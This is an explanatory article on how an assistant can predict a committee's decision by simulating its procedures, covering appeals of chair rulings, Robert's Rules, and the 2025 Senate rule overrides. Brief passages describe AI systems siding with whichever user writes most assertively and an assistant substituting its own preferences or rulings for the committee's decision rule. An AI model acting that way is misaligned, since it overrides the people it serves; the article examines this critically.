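# Disputed procedure and changes to the rules in simulated committee deliberation

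## What is simulated committee deliberation, and where do disputes about procedure enter?

Simulated committee deliberation is a step-by-step prediction of how a particular committee would discuss and vote on a question it has not yet decided. An assistant that acts for a committee, whether an AI system or a human secretary, can use such a prediction when its instructions leave a question unanswered. The assistant works out what the members would decide if they deliberated for longer under their own procedures, and then acts on that prediction.

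The method is harder to apply when members disagree about procedure. A member may appeal a ruling by the chair, a majority may push through a measure without the number of votes the rules require, or each side may cite a different set of rules. A simulation detailed enough to include the debate and the vote may also have to include the procedural dispute, and the predicted decision can depend on how that dispute ends.

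### Acting for people who disagree

Incomplete orders are an old problem in law. Posner (1986), in *Formalism, Realism, and Interpretation*, imagined a platoon commander who finds an enemy pillbox in his way. He can attack it head on or go around it to the left. He radios for orders, hears the word "Go", and loses the connection. Doing nothing would be a mistake, since his superior plainly wanted him to get past the pillbox. He should ask what his superior would have wanted him to do if communications failed, and Posner thought judges should ask the same question when a statute is unclear.

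An assistant that can ask the committee what it wants should do so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instructs Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what people want, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But a committee that meets four times a year cannot always answer in time, and an assistant that sent back every small question would not be much use. The assistant therefore simulates the committee's deliberation on questions that cannot wait or are not worth a meeting.

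A committee's wishes are harder to guess than a company commander's because its members want different things. The appeals judge Easterbrook (2010) made this objection to Posner's analogy in *Judges as Honest Agents*. In stories about soldiers and secretaries, the agent acts for one living person, the principal, who has one aim. A statute has many drafters with conflicting aims, so an agent who fills its gaps helps some members of the winning coalition at the expense of others, and may even help the losers.

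AI assistants face this difficulty in practice. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks in which one assistant serves several users, and found that leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' instructions conflicted. Developers usually train models as if all instructions came from one person, so the models learn no rule for settling conflicts and may side with whoever writes most assertively. In the paper's formal model, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities within limits set by an explicit policy, but the weights have to come from outside. The tests supplied them, in one case by giving a chief executive's order precedence over an engineer's. Yang and colleagues left the general problem of combining conflicting preferences to later work.

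On paper, a committee solves that general problem with a chair, an order of business, and a set number of votes needed to pass a motion.

### Why the prediction runs through the committee's own rules

The closest forerunner of the method is a theory of how judges should read unclear statutes. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) argues that a judge who has exhausted the legal materials can estimate the legislature's "enactable preferences", the preferences that would become law if the legislative process took up the issue and resolved it. He rejects the view, which he attributes to most American law schools, that such a judge has no choice but to pick the outcome he or she thinks best. Courts already do something similar with contracts. If a contract omits the date of payment, they make payment due on delivery because they believe most parties would want that, without pretending that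 the parties had it in mind.

That definition leaves out opinion polls, the private wishes of legislators, and the bare majority view. A majority may fail to pass a bill if a key committee opposes it, or if the executive will veto it and the majority falls short of the supermajority (a required share of votes larger than a simple majority) needed to override the veto. Elhauge accepts these obstacles because the political process is supposed to determine what is desirable, so whoever completes the statute should follow that process too. The argument carries over to a committee fairly directly. An assistant that averaged the members' opinions, or picked the option it thought would do the most good, would be replacing the committee's decision rule with its own.

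Some proposals for AI deliberately use another rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper, includes a prompt for "virtual bargaining", in which a model simulates the agreement that everyone with a stake in a matter would reach under idealised conditions, with all of them present and seeking mutual benefit. This may well be a good way to find a fair answer, but it is a poor way to predict what a given committee would do, since real members can be indifferent to mutual benefit and outvote the people who care about it.

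Procedure matters because the same opinions can lead to different decisions. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, give an example with three voters, who rank three options as a-b-c, b-a-c and c-a-b. Under the successive procedure, which many parliaments in continental Europe use, members take the options in order and accept the first one that a majority prefers to everything still to come. If the order is a, b, c, then a is rejected, because only one voter ranks it above both of the others, and b beats c by two votes to one. Under the amendment procedure, which the British Parliament and the US Congress use, two options are compared and the winner meets the next. With the same order, a beats b and then c, so a wins. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), a study prompted by a flying club's vote on which aircraft to keep, concluded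 that within some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone. That range may be narrow, since Bredereck and colleagues found that successful control of the agenda was very rare in real voting data.

The way a body combines its members' judgments can affect its decisions even when nobody is manipulating anything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a real grant-making process in which twelve recommenders estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant, and software simulated many ways of delegating the funder's decision to them. The recommenders worked in three panels, and the fund added a synthetic recommender that used the equally weighted average of all their estimates. One applicant, The Future Society, received nothing from any panel but $97,000 from the synthetic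 recommender, even though the synthetic recommender had less money to allocate than any panel.

The prediction is still difficult. Easterbrook thinks that judges who try to forecast legislatures fail more often than they succeed. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that only direct purchasers could sue under the antitrust laws. A dissenting justice was sure that Congress would soon let indirect purchasers sue as well, but thirty-three years later it had not. In another case, federal law disregarded a conviction once a state had restored the offender's civil rights. An appeals court was confident that Congress would have extended the same leniency to offenders who had never lost those rights, but Congress had decided the opposite in a neighbouring provision. Easterbrook also notes that laws pass as packages, so a forecast about one issue can miss the trade that would have led to its passage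 or defeat.

Two cases picked by an opponent do not establish a failure rate, and a small committee is a better subject for simulation than Congress. Its members are alive, the assistant can read their minutes, and they can correct the assistant at the next meeting. Trading one issue for another remains a problem, as does Easterbrook's suspicion that a judge who confidently predicts that Congress will enact X really means "I favor X". An assistant with its own views could make the same mistake, and more freedom to interpret the committee's procedures makes that mistake easier.

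Simulations with language models are not yet a tested remedy. Some are quite elaborate. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, for example, simulated Swiss lawmakers deliberated to produce party positions (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). But *Habermolt* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly used such simulations to test hypotheses rather than to reach decisions, and *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) finds that the simulated groups can agree too readily.

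### Rules about rules

Elhauge's definition assumes a known procedure for deciding the question. Distinguishing two levels of rule helps show what happens when there isn't one. First-order rules, such as "a grant needs five votes", are for deciding ordinary business. Second-order rules, such as "five votes reverse a ruling by the chair", govern how other rules are interpreted, suspended or changed.

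First-order rules are effectively fixed for most meetings, but they can change. Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". A threshold of six votes, for example, exists because earlier members wanted it, and the present members may want something else. Second-order rules govern whether and how they can change it.

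Disputes reach this second level in several ways, most commonly through an appealed ruling. A member raises a point of order, claiming that a rule is being broken. The chair rules on it, and a member who dislikes the ruling can appeal by asking the whole body to vote on whether to uphold it. Everyone involved may accept the same rule and sincerely disagree about what it means.

A majority can also override a rule that requires more votes than the majority has, without announcing it. It can appeal a ruling and vote for an interpretation that the text doesn't support. The minutes will then show the same motion and vote count as in a sincere disagreement about meaning. The difference is that in an override, the rule's meaning was clear before the vote.

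A committee's rulebook is the body of written rules, precedents and customs that it treats as binding. If members disagree about which rulebook binds them, a vote may not settle the dispute, because they may also disagree about how many votes are needed to settle it.

### A nine-member grants committee

In an invented example, a committee of nine gives away a foundation's money and tells its assistant to fund the best climate proposals. One of the strongest proposals comes from a group that sues polluters, and the instruction does not specify whether litigation groups are eligible. The committee will not meet again before the deadline.

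An ordinary grant needs five votes. A grant for "advocacy" needs six, and so does any amendment to that rule. Five votes can reverse a ruling by the chair. After a full discussion, five members would favour funding litigation groups and four would oppose it, the chair's vote included. For simplicity, suppose that these positions are certain and that members vote on procedure in whatever way helps their side.

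A poll of the members always comes out five to four for eligible. When the committee decides the question under its rules, the result depends on what the rules are and what the simulated members are allowed to do with them. The example has three versions.

| Version | Relevant text | Litigation groups are not eligible if | Litigation groups are eligible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six votes for "advocacy", with no definition | the chair rules that litigation is advocacy, and the simulation stops there | the chair rules that it is not, or five members reverse the chair on appeal |
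| B | Six votes for "advocacy, including litigation" | the written threshold holds | five members override it |
| C | As in B, but under the parent foundation's bylaws all committee decisions are by majority | the committee's own rule governs | the bylaws govern |

Suppose the chair in version A rules against the litigation groups. The grant then needs six votes and has five. If a supporter appeals, those five votes reverse the ruling, and the grant becomes ordinary business, which five votes can approve. If the chair rules the other way, the four opponents can appeal, but they are one vote short of reversing the ruling. So the chair's opinion decides the matter only if the simulation leaves out appeals. An assistant that skips this exchange and settles the meaning of "advocacy" itself is in effect acting as a chair whose rulings can't be appealed.

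Version B can be simulated in two ways. With frozen rules, the rules in force when the committee gave its instruction cannot change. Five votes are then too few to approve the grant or to amend the threshold, so the answer is no. With played-out rules, the simulated members may reinterpret or change the rules as the real ones could. A supporter might claim that five votes are enough. The chair correctly rules that they are not, but five members overturn the ruling, and the grant passes with five votes although the text still requires six. This result depends heavily on the assumption that members vote on procedure as they vote on substance. If one of the five wants to fund litigation but will not vote for a reading she knows to be false, the appeal gets only four votes and the answer is again no.

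Elhauge asks a related question about legislatures, which is whether a court should follow the preferences of the legislature that passed the statute or those of the current one. Easterbrook chooses the legislature that passed it, because only what legislators enact during their terms, and by the required forms, is law. Frozen rules apply similar reasoning to procedure, though the comparison is loose because the same nine people may be on the committee throughout.

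In version C, two rules conflict even if everyone reads them correctly. The committee's rule clearly requires six votes, the foundation's bylaws clearly require a majority, and five out of nine is a majority. Freezing the rules does not resolve the conflict, because both documents were in force when the committee gave its instruction. The assistant has to predict which document would prevail, which depends partly on who decides. If the committee decides by five votes, the supporters win. If the foundation's board decides, the outcome depends on people outside the committee, whom a simulation of the committee alone would leave out.

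## How is a chair's ruling challenged, and who has the last word?

Version A of the grants example assumes that five members can reverse the chair's reading of "advocacy". Real assemblies differ on whether members can overrule the chair. Many American societies follow *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that Henry Robert first published in 1876, which gives members the last word on most rulings. In the British House of Commons, the Speaker has the last word. Both chambers of the US Congress let members appeal. Appeals occasionally succeed in the Senate, but none has succeeded in the House of Representatives for more than half a century.

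### From objection to vote under Robert's Rules

The 1915 edition of the manual sets out the sequence in its chapter *Incidental Motions*. A member may interrupt a speaker to raise a point of order, and nobody has to second it. The chair rules without debate but may first ask experienced members for advice. They should usually give it sitting down so that it does not look like debate.

A member must object to a breach when it happens. One case in the Robert's Rules Association's *Official Interpretations* concerns a society that limited its donations to any one charity to $500. A member gave notice of a motion to raise the limit to $750, but at the meeting the members amended the figure to $1,000. Because this went beyond the notice, the motion now needed two-thirds of the votes or a majority of the entire membership, instead of a simple majority. It got 32 votes to 30, the chair announced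 that it had passed, and nobody objected until after the meeting. The association answered that the chair had made a mistake, but that it was too late to object and the new limit stood. A simulation that automatically enforced the voting threshold would have wrongly predicted that the limit stayed at $500.

Some objections can be raised at any time, including an objection that a motion conflicts with the bylaws. For most others, predicting the outcome depends on whether anyone in the room will notice the breach and care enough to speak up.

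Any member can appeal the chair's ruling if another member seconds the appeal. They must do so immediately, before any other debate or business. Members can't appeal the chair's answer to a question about how a rule works, because it isn't a ruling. Wilson's *Appeals* (2010), written for college faculty, assures readers that appealing is not impolite and that chairs often welcome an appeal because it relieves them of responsibility. This reassurance suggests that some members keep quiet when they disagree with a ruling.

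Members can debate an appeal unless it concerns bad manners, the rules of speaking or the priority of business, or arises while they are dealing with an undebatable question. Each member may speak once in the debate, but the chair may speak twice, at the beginning and at the end. An organisation's own bylaws or special rules can replace these defaults, according to the Robert's Rules Association's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For example, a committee of Adult Children of Alcoholics (2026) proposed giving the chair and the member who appeals up to 90 seconds each to state their reasons.

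The chair then asks, "Shall the decision of the chair stand as the judgment of the assembly?" A ruling stands until a majority reverses it, so a tie upholds it and the chair's side needs only half the votes. A chair who is a member of the assembly may vote to create a tie.

If a new point of order comes up while an appeal is pending, the chair decides it and nobody can appeal the ruling, though members can question it later, when no other business is pending. Without this limit, members could appeal rulings about appeals indefinitely. A chair who is unsure how to rule can instead submit the point of order to the members, and nobody can appeal their decision.

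### What an appeal cannot change

A chair need not accept every appeal. Civility's *How to Appeal a Ruling by the Chair* quotes the test in the current Robert's Rules, which bars an appeal on a question "about which there cannot possibly be two reasonable opinions". Version A does not define "advocacy", so reasonable people can disagree about it and an appeal should go ahead. Version B names litigation, so a chair who followed Robert's Rules could refuse to put the appeal to a vote.

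Dummies' *Robert's Rules* (2016) treats the meaning of bylaws similarly. A majority can choose between reasonable readings of an ambiguous bylaw, but even a unanimous vote cannot change the meaning of a clear one unless the members amend it. Before voting on an ambiguity, members should apply principles of interpretation. For instance, a specific rule prevails over a general one, and a reading that makes another bylaw absurd should be rejected in favor of one that does not. After the vote, the society should amend the ambiguous text as soon as it can, so that its meaning does not depend on who attends the next meeting.

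If an appeal could change a clear rule, a majority without enough votes to amend the rule could change it by reinterpreting it. The 1915 edition also limits such a majority's power to suspend the rule. Members can suspend some rules for a particular purpose, but not when as many members vote against suspension as are in the minority that the rule protects. A six-vote threshold in a committee of nine protects a minority of four, so the four opponents of litigation grants could block a suspension.

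Someone has to decide whether a rule is clear, so the ban on reinterpreting clear rules restrains a majority only if the majority admits that the rule is clear or another body can overrule it. At a general assembly of the Presbyterian Church in America, two members of a review committee tried to present a minority report. The moderator ruled that the assembly should not hear it, and the assembly upheld him on appeal by 970 votes to 856. The Aquila Report's *Minority Reports, CCB, the SJC, Part 1* argues that this was a mistake. The church's rules said that a committee minority "shall have the privilege" of presenting its report, and made no exception for this committee. On that view, the rule was clear and only an amendment could have kept the report out, but the assembly did not hear it.

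Some organisations have a body that can rule on a dispute after the meeting ends. In July 2022 a convention of the Libertarian Party of Michigan removed the party's chair and held elections to fill several vacant offices. An objection at the convention failed. The party's bylaws gave a judicial committee the power to decide alleged violations, and the former chair took his case there in November. The committee hired a professional parliamentarian, Martin (2022), who advised that the removal was valid but the elections were not. Members had not received enough notice of the elections, and because notice protects people who are absent, the objection was still in time months later. The party had routinely filled some of these posts without notice, but Martin considered this irrelevant because a custom gives way to a written rule once someone raises a point of order about the conflict.

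A chair might also refuse an appeal that they should accept. *Robert's Rules* gives members ways around this, and *Meeting Tip 31* calls it a myth that members can do nothing about a chair who ignores them. The Robert's Rules Association confirms that one remedy is to suspend the rules by a two-thirds vote and put someone else in the chair for that session. In the grants committee that would take six votes, so the five supporters would need one more.

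### The US Senate

In the U.S. Senate, the presiding officer rules on most points of order, but usually gives the ruling that the parliamentarian advises. The parliamentarian is a nonpartisan official who sits just below the presiding officer and looks up how the Senate handled similar questions. In the preface to *Floyd M. Riddick*, its oral history of one parliamentarian, the Senate recalls that people called the parliamentarian "virtually a ventriloquist" because presiding officers so often repeated his words verbatim.

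The parliamentarian only advises the chair. Senator Alex Padilla wrote in *Overturning the Senate Parliamentarian* (2025), a memo to his fellow Democrats, that presiding officers almost always follow the advice, but that Vice President Hubert Humphrey ignored it in 1969. The majority leader can also replace the parliamentarian, and leaders of both parties have done so, as Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) recounts. In June 2026 President Trump called on the majority leader, John Thune, to fire the current parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, but Thune defended her. Her advice is so far a very good guide to how the chair will rule, but a weaker one to how senators will vote on an appeal.

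Senate procedure favours the chair's ruling in most circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025). Senators can usually debate an appeal at length, and ending the debate may require cloture, the Senate's procedure for closing debate, which takes three-fifths of senators on most legislation. But any senator can move to table, or kill, the appeal, and if a majority agrees, the ruling stands. A majority can therefore uphold a ruling quickly, but may need sixty votes just to reach a vote on reversing one. Once the Senate has invoked cloture on the underlying business, appeals go to a vote without debate, so a simple majority can reverse the chair. On most budget questions, however, reversing the chair takes three-fifths of the whole Senate.

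Under Robert's Rules, tabling an appeal sets it aside temporarily, whereas in the Senate it settles the appeal. If the ruling affects the main question, Robert's Rules tables that question too. An assistant that assumed the Senate's meaning in a body that follows Robert's Rules would predict a final decision when the members had only postponed one.

The presiding officer can also submit a point of order to the Senate, most often because no rule or precedent covers the issue. Some questions, such as whether a measure is constitutional, always go to the senators. A submitted point of order needs a majority to succeed, and tabling it defeats it permanently.

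Whichever route the Senate takes, the result can become a precedent, an earlier ruling or vote on procedure that guides later ones. Votes of the Senate carry the most authority, followed by rulings on which nobody forced a vote, and then the chair's replies to questions about procedure. Tabling an appeal does not create a precedent in the same way, because the senators have not voted directly on the question, but the chair's ruling stands and may still have some authority. A simulation that continues past the first dispute would have to keep track of these differences.

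### How often the Senate reverses its chair

Padilla's memo of May 2025 cited a Congressional Research Service count of 35 reversals since 1965, only six of them in the previous thirty years. He had a reason to stress their rarity, since he was trying to stop the Republican majority from overriding the parliamentarian on California's clean-air rules. Still, the figure of six looks about right. The Congressional Research Service's report mentions reversals in 2013 and 2017 and two in 2019, and Padilla mentions one in 2022 but gives no date for the sixth. The Senate added at least one more in September 2025, when it reversed the chair so that it could confirm nominees in groups.

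That is about one reversal a year in the first half of the period and one every five years in the second. The kind of question also changed. More than half of the 35 reversals came before 1995 and concerned whether an amendment was relevant to a bill or wrongly put policy into a spending bill. According to Padilla, these reversals mattered little because the bills still needed sixty votes to end debate. The reversals of 2013, 2017 and 2019 all reduced the votes or time needed to confirm nominees.

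The count also leaves out some procedural disputes that the senators settled themselves. On 21 May 2025, two days after Padilla's memo, the presiding officer submitted two points of order to the Senate without ruling on them, so there was no ruling to reverse.

An assistant simulating the Senate could reasonably assume that the chair will win an appeal, unless the majority party wants the ruling overturned. The Congressional Research Service notes that appeals are not unusual but reversals are. But that overall record includes many appeals that the majority had no interest in winning, so it is a poor guide to cases like those in 2013 and 2017, when the majority party wanted the ruling overturned.

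### The US House and the British Commons

Members of the US House have a strong formal right to appeal the chair's rulings, but in practice they lose. The House manual describes this right as insurance against arbitrary control by the Speaker, and as one that nobody can take away from the House. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the House of Representatives* (2025) found 17 appeals on points of order in the Congress of 2017 and 2018. The House tabled 16 of them and upheld the other ruling by voice vote. Nobody appealed between November 2019 and October 2025.

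The Congressional Research Service gives two explanations. The Speaker follows the advice of the House parliamentarian, which rests on a large body of precedent, so the rulings are generally correct. The Speaker also leads the majority party, whose members can be expected to support their leader. The two explanations imply different outcomes when a ruling is plainly wrong, but the record contains too few such rulings to test one against the other. The House tries to keep procedure and substance separate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, members debating an appeal may not discuss the merits of the underlying proposal, though they can still consider those merits when they vote.

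Members of the British House of Commons cannot appeal against a ruling by the Speaker. They can challenge it only by a separate motion, as the Speaker explained in Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. Committees work in much the same way. In Hansard (1928), the Speaker confirmed that members could not appeal to him from the chairman of a committee, and the remedy under discussion was a motion condemning the chairman. When one member asked whether the committee's proceedings would be invalid if the House then found that the chairman had acted wrongly, the Speaker declined to give an opinion.

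The Speaker of the House of Commons has a good deal of power over procedure. In January 2019, during the arguments over Brexit, Speaker John Bercow allowed a vote on a backbencher's amendment. Mark Francois, a Conservative MP, read out an order the House had passed the month before, that only a minister could move to vary. Parallel Parliament's *Mark Francois* (2019) records him saying that in 18 years he had never known a Speaker overrule a motion of the House. He could complain in a point of order but could not ask the House to vote on the ruling immediately. Two months later Bercow ruled that the government could not bring back its defeated withdrawal agreement without substantial changes. He relied on Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which says that whether two motions are the same is "finally a matter for the judgement of the Chair", as quoted in The Herald's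 *What powers does the Speaker have and what is the Erskine May*.

Parliaments on the British model can work differently. Canada's House of Commons could overturn its Speaker's rulings until 1965, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Parliamentary Procedure*, and has not allowed challenges since. The House in Review's *Balancing act* (2019) describes a chamber where a member can still immediately move "That the House dissent from the ruling of the President", though members very rarely do. An assistant has to look up who holds the final vote in the body it serves, because it cannot infer this from the type of body.

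### Version A again

To simulate version A, the assistant first needs to estimate the chair's likely ruling from the text, earlier rulings and whoever advises the chair. It then needs to know how each member would vote on the ruling, which may differ from how that member would vote on the grant.

Suppose an opponent of the grant raises a point of order, claiming that litigation is advocacy and the grant therefore needs six votes. The committee follows Robert's Rules, and the losing side always appeals if it can. All five supporters vote for the grant itself in every case below. The cases differ only in what the chair does and how one supporter votes on the point of order.

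| The chair | All five supporters vote that litigation is not advocacy | One supporter abstains on the point of order | One supporter votes that litigation is advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules that litigation is advocacy | funded: members reverse the ruling, 5–4 | not funded: the ruling stands on a 4–4 tie | not funded: members uphold the ruling, 5–4 |
| rules that it is not | funded: the appeal gets only four votes | funded: the ruling stands on a 4–4 tie | not funded: members reverse the ruling, 5–4 |
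| submits the question | funded: the objection loses, 5–4 | funded: the objection fails on a 4–4 tie | not funded: the objection wins, 5–4 |

The chair's choice changes the result only when one supporter abstains. If all nine members vote according to their own reading of "advocacy", one reading has at least five votes and wins however the chair rules. The chair's ruling matters more if members are reluctant to appeal or if some defer to the chair. If one of the five supporters always votes to uphold a ruling, the other eight split evenly and the chair in effect decides whether the group gets its money.

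Members' readings will usually be uncertain. Suppose each of the five supporters has a 90 per cent chance of voting that litigation is not advocacy, while all four opponents are sure to vote that it is. The grant passes only if all five supporters vote that it is not. If their votes are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If the same argument would persuade either all of them or none, the chance is 90 per cent.

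These figures depend on the committee having the last word by a simple majority. If reversing the chair took six votes, the five supporters together could not overturn an unfavourable ruling. If the chair's rulings were final, as in the Commons, the assistant would have to predict only the chair's reading. If the foundation's board heard appeals from the committee, the assistant would have to simulate the board as well.

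## How can a simple majority set aside a rule that requires more votes?

A majority that lacks the votes to amend a rule can sometimes vote that the rule means something else. In the US Senate, the majority waits for the chair to apply the rule correctly, then appeals the ruling and overturns it by a simple majority vote. The written rule stays the same, but the vote sets a precedent that departs from it, and the chair follows that precedent from then on. Senators call this the nuclear option. The majority used it openly in September 2025. That May, it had achieved a similar result while denying that it had overruled anyone.

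### Confirming nominees in groups, September 2025

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and wanted to confirm President Trump's nominees faster. Earlier minorities had let most minor nominees through without a recorded vote, but the Democrats insisted on separate votes and debate time for each one. Senator James Lankford estimated in the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2025) that clearing the backlog would take about 900 hours. The Senate could consider several nominees together only if no senator objected.

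Republicans could have tried to amend the rules. A majority can adopt an amendment, but ending debate on one takes two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if everyone votes. In the Congressional Record (2025) for 9 September, Senator John Cornyn called the plan to overrule the parliamentarian and set a precedent "an alternative to a formal rule change which takes 67 votes".

The day before, Majority Leader John Thune had submitted a resolution that would let the Senate take up 48 named nominations together. He asked the Senate to consider it immediately and then objected to his own request, which put the resolution on the executive calendar without sending it to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes the votes that followed.

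| Date | Question | Yes–no | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Table the point of order that this is legislative business? | 53–46 | The resolution counts as executive business |
| 9 September | Take up the resolution? | 53–45 | Debate can begin |
| 11 September | End debate (cloture)? | 52–47 | Fails, because it needs 60 |
| 11 September | Reconsider the cloture vote? | 52–45 | The Senate will vote on cloture again |
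| 11 September | Shall the chair's decision stand? | 45–53 | The ruling falls, and a simple majority is now enough |
| 11 September | End debate (cloture)? | 53–43 | Succeeds |

The first vote decided whether the resolution was legislative business. Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, had raised a point of order that it was. If so, a committee would have had to report it, and Thune would have needed 60 votes just to take it up. The chair said the Senate had never considered the question and submitted it to the senators, who defeated the point of order by tabling it.

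Cloture then failed, as expected. Thune himself voted against it, because only a senator on the winning side can ask the Senate to reconsider a vote.

Thune needed the Senate to reconsider the failed vote because of the rules on debating appeals. After that vote, the Senate was back on the resolution itself, which senators could debate without limit. An appeal against the 60-vote requirement at that moment would also have been open to unlimited debate, so Thune would have needed 60 votes to bring it to a vote. Tabling his own appeal would have upheld the ruling he wanted to reverse. But senators cannot debate a cloture vote or a motion to reconsider one. Once the Senate had agreed to reconsider, its next business was another cloture vote, so an appeal made just before that vote had to be decided without debate.

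Thune then raised a point of order, claiming that, consistent with a 2013 precedent, a simple majority could end debate on a resolution of this kind. The chair ruled against him because the 2013 precedent covered only single nominations, not resolutions. Thune appealed, and all 53 Republicans voted to reverse the ruling. The chair then announced that the second cloture vote had succeeded under "the precedent of September 11, 2025". The log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Thursday, September 11, 2025* (2025) puts the announcement 45 minutes after the point of order.

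In the Senate, a ruling under appeal is overturned unless a majority supports it, according to a manual quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress* (2016). Thune had some votes to spare, since five Republicans would have had to switch sides to save this ruling. Under *Robert's Rules*, where a tie upholds the chair, four would have been enough.

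The Senate had to overturn the chair twice. The first reversal covered the resolution that allowed the 48 nominations to be grouped, but the nominations needed their own cloture vote, and the chair held that this vote still required three-fifths. On 17 September the Senate repeated the steps. Cloture failed 51–48, the Senate voted 51–47 to reconsider, the vote to uphold the chair's ruling failed 47–52, and cloture succeeded 52–47. A simulation that stopped after the first reversal would have left the nominations blocked at their own cloture vote.

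The dispute could also have ended in a compromise. On the afternoon of 11 September, Lankford said that 60 senators were ready to support a standing rule for groups of up to 15 nominees. A vote that day required everyone's consent, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who had worked on the compromise, objected. He doubted that the proposal had 60 votes and wanted to keep negotiating until Monday, on terms that would not have delayed the majority. Thune objected in turn, saying that the idea had been around for two years. Schatz thought the two sides were "94 percent of the way there". A simulation of that afternoon that included only the old rule and the override would have left out a bargain that senators on both sides took seriously.

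### The same words with a different effect

The Senate did not change the text of Rule XXII, its rule on cloture. The Congressional Research Service calls this a key feature of change by precedent and quotes former senator Judd Gregg: "In the parliamentary process, precedent is what controls."

The procedure was still in use in December 2026. On December 2, Neenan (2026), in *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package of Trump Nominees*, reported that Republicans hoped to confirm 103 nominees together before Congress changed hands. The next day the Senate voted 51–36 to end debate on another resolution allowing a group of nominations, with 13 senators absent. Yeas & Nays' *Senate roll call 293* (2026) lists 44 votes as the number needed. An assistant that had read the written rules but not the precedents would have expected the motion to need 60 votes and predicted that it would fail.

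The new precedents are also narrow. They do not cover most federal judges or the 21 highest executive posts, such as secretary of state, and most legislation still needs a three-fifths vote for cloture. Republicans could probably have ended that requirement the same way. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) explains that some held back because they expected to be in the minority again.

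Earlier majorities had used the method three times since 2013:

- On 21 November 2013 the Democrats, under Harry Reid, lowered the threshold for cloture to a simple majority for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court.
- In 2017 the Republicans, under Mitch McConnell, did the same for the Supreme Court. McConnell had seethed about the change in 2013, according to The Fulcrum's *presidential outcome may portend the senate filibusters finish*.
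- On 3 April 2019 the Republicans cut the time for debate after cloture from thirty hours to two for district judges and most executive posts.

Senators who vote to overturn a ruling by the chair often say that they are only interpreting the rules. In 2013, however, the Senate overturned a ruling that the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service describes as correct.

A chair who sides with the majority could rule in its favour, so that it would not have to reverse a ruling. Reformers tried this in 1969, when Vice President Hubert Humphrey was in the chair. Humphrey announced in advance that a simple majority would be enough to end debate on changing the cloture rule at the start of a new Congress. The vote was 51–47, well short of two-thirds, and he declared that cloture had succeeded. An opponent appealed, and the Senate overturned the ruling 53–45, after the leaders of both parties had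 persuaded six senators who favoured majority cloture to vote against it.

The vote on Thune's appeal in 2025 happened to have the same count, but it reversed a chair who had applied the written threshold, whereas the 1969 vote reversed one who had departed from it. So even when an assistant expects that a ruling will probably be overturned, it also has to predict which way the chair will rule to judge whether the threshold will survive.

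### California's emissions waivers, May 2025

The dispute in May concerned the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel federal agency rules. Resolutions under the Act need only a simple majority in the Senate, because the Act protects them from filibusters. Republicans wanted to use the Act against three waivers that allowed California to set stricter vehicle emissions standards than federal ones.

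Reynolds's *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act* recounts that the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded in 2023 that an earlier waiver for California was not a rule under the Act. The Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless sent the three waivers to Congress as rules in February 2025. The parliamentarian followed the Government Accountability Office and advised that the resolutions against the waivers did not qualify for the Act's protection.

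Thune had said in January that overruling the parliamentarian would be akin to killing the filibuster, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections*. Some of his colleagues agreed. Senator Susan Collins supported the resolutions but did not want to vote to overturn the parliamentarian, and she told reporters that Thune had found a way to avoid such a vote. Roll Call's *Senate sidesteps parliamentarian, widens reach of CRA* cites her comment as one reason for what the Senate did next.

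On 21 May, while the Senate was debating a different resolution, about hydrogen vehicles, Thune raised two points of order. The first was that the Act allows points of order. One of its subsections waives "all points of order" against these resolutions, but another provides for appeals from the chair's decisions, which seems to imply that some can arise. The second was that a resolution qualifies if it meets the Act's formal requirements. An agency could then settle the matter by submitting something as a rule.

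The chair, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, did not rule on either of Thune's points of order. Each time, she said the Senate had not considered the question before and submitted it to the senators for a vote. Schumer tried to table the first question and lost 46–52. He then moved to recess for 90 minutes and, when that failed, for 60, 30, 15 and 10. Finally, he moved to adjourn. Both points of order passed 51–46, and the Senate then canceled the waivers by simple majority.

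The two parties still disagree about whether this was the nuclear option. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2025), Thune argued that the Senate should decide the question for itself because it was new. He said the Accountability Office had never before declared that something an agency submitted as a rule was not one. He compared the dispute to one the year before, when a Democrat objected that a resolution did not qualify for fast treatment under the War Powers Act. The chair submitted that question to the Senate, he said, and nobody "cried nuclear".

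Padilla (2025), in *Recap and Implications of Senate Republicans Going Nuclear on the CRA*, answered that the comparison fails. In the War Powers case, the parliamentarian had declined to decide because the question was a factual one about hostilities, but in May she had decided, as Capito confirmed from the chair. Padilla also accused the majority of overriding the plain text of a statute. In his view, the Senate alone had repealed part of a law that both chambers had passed and a president had signed.

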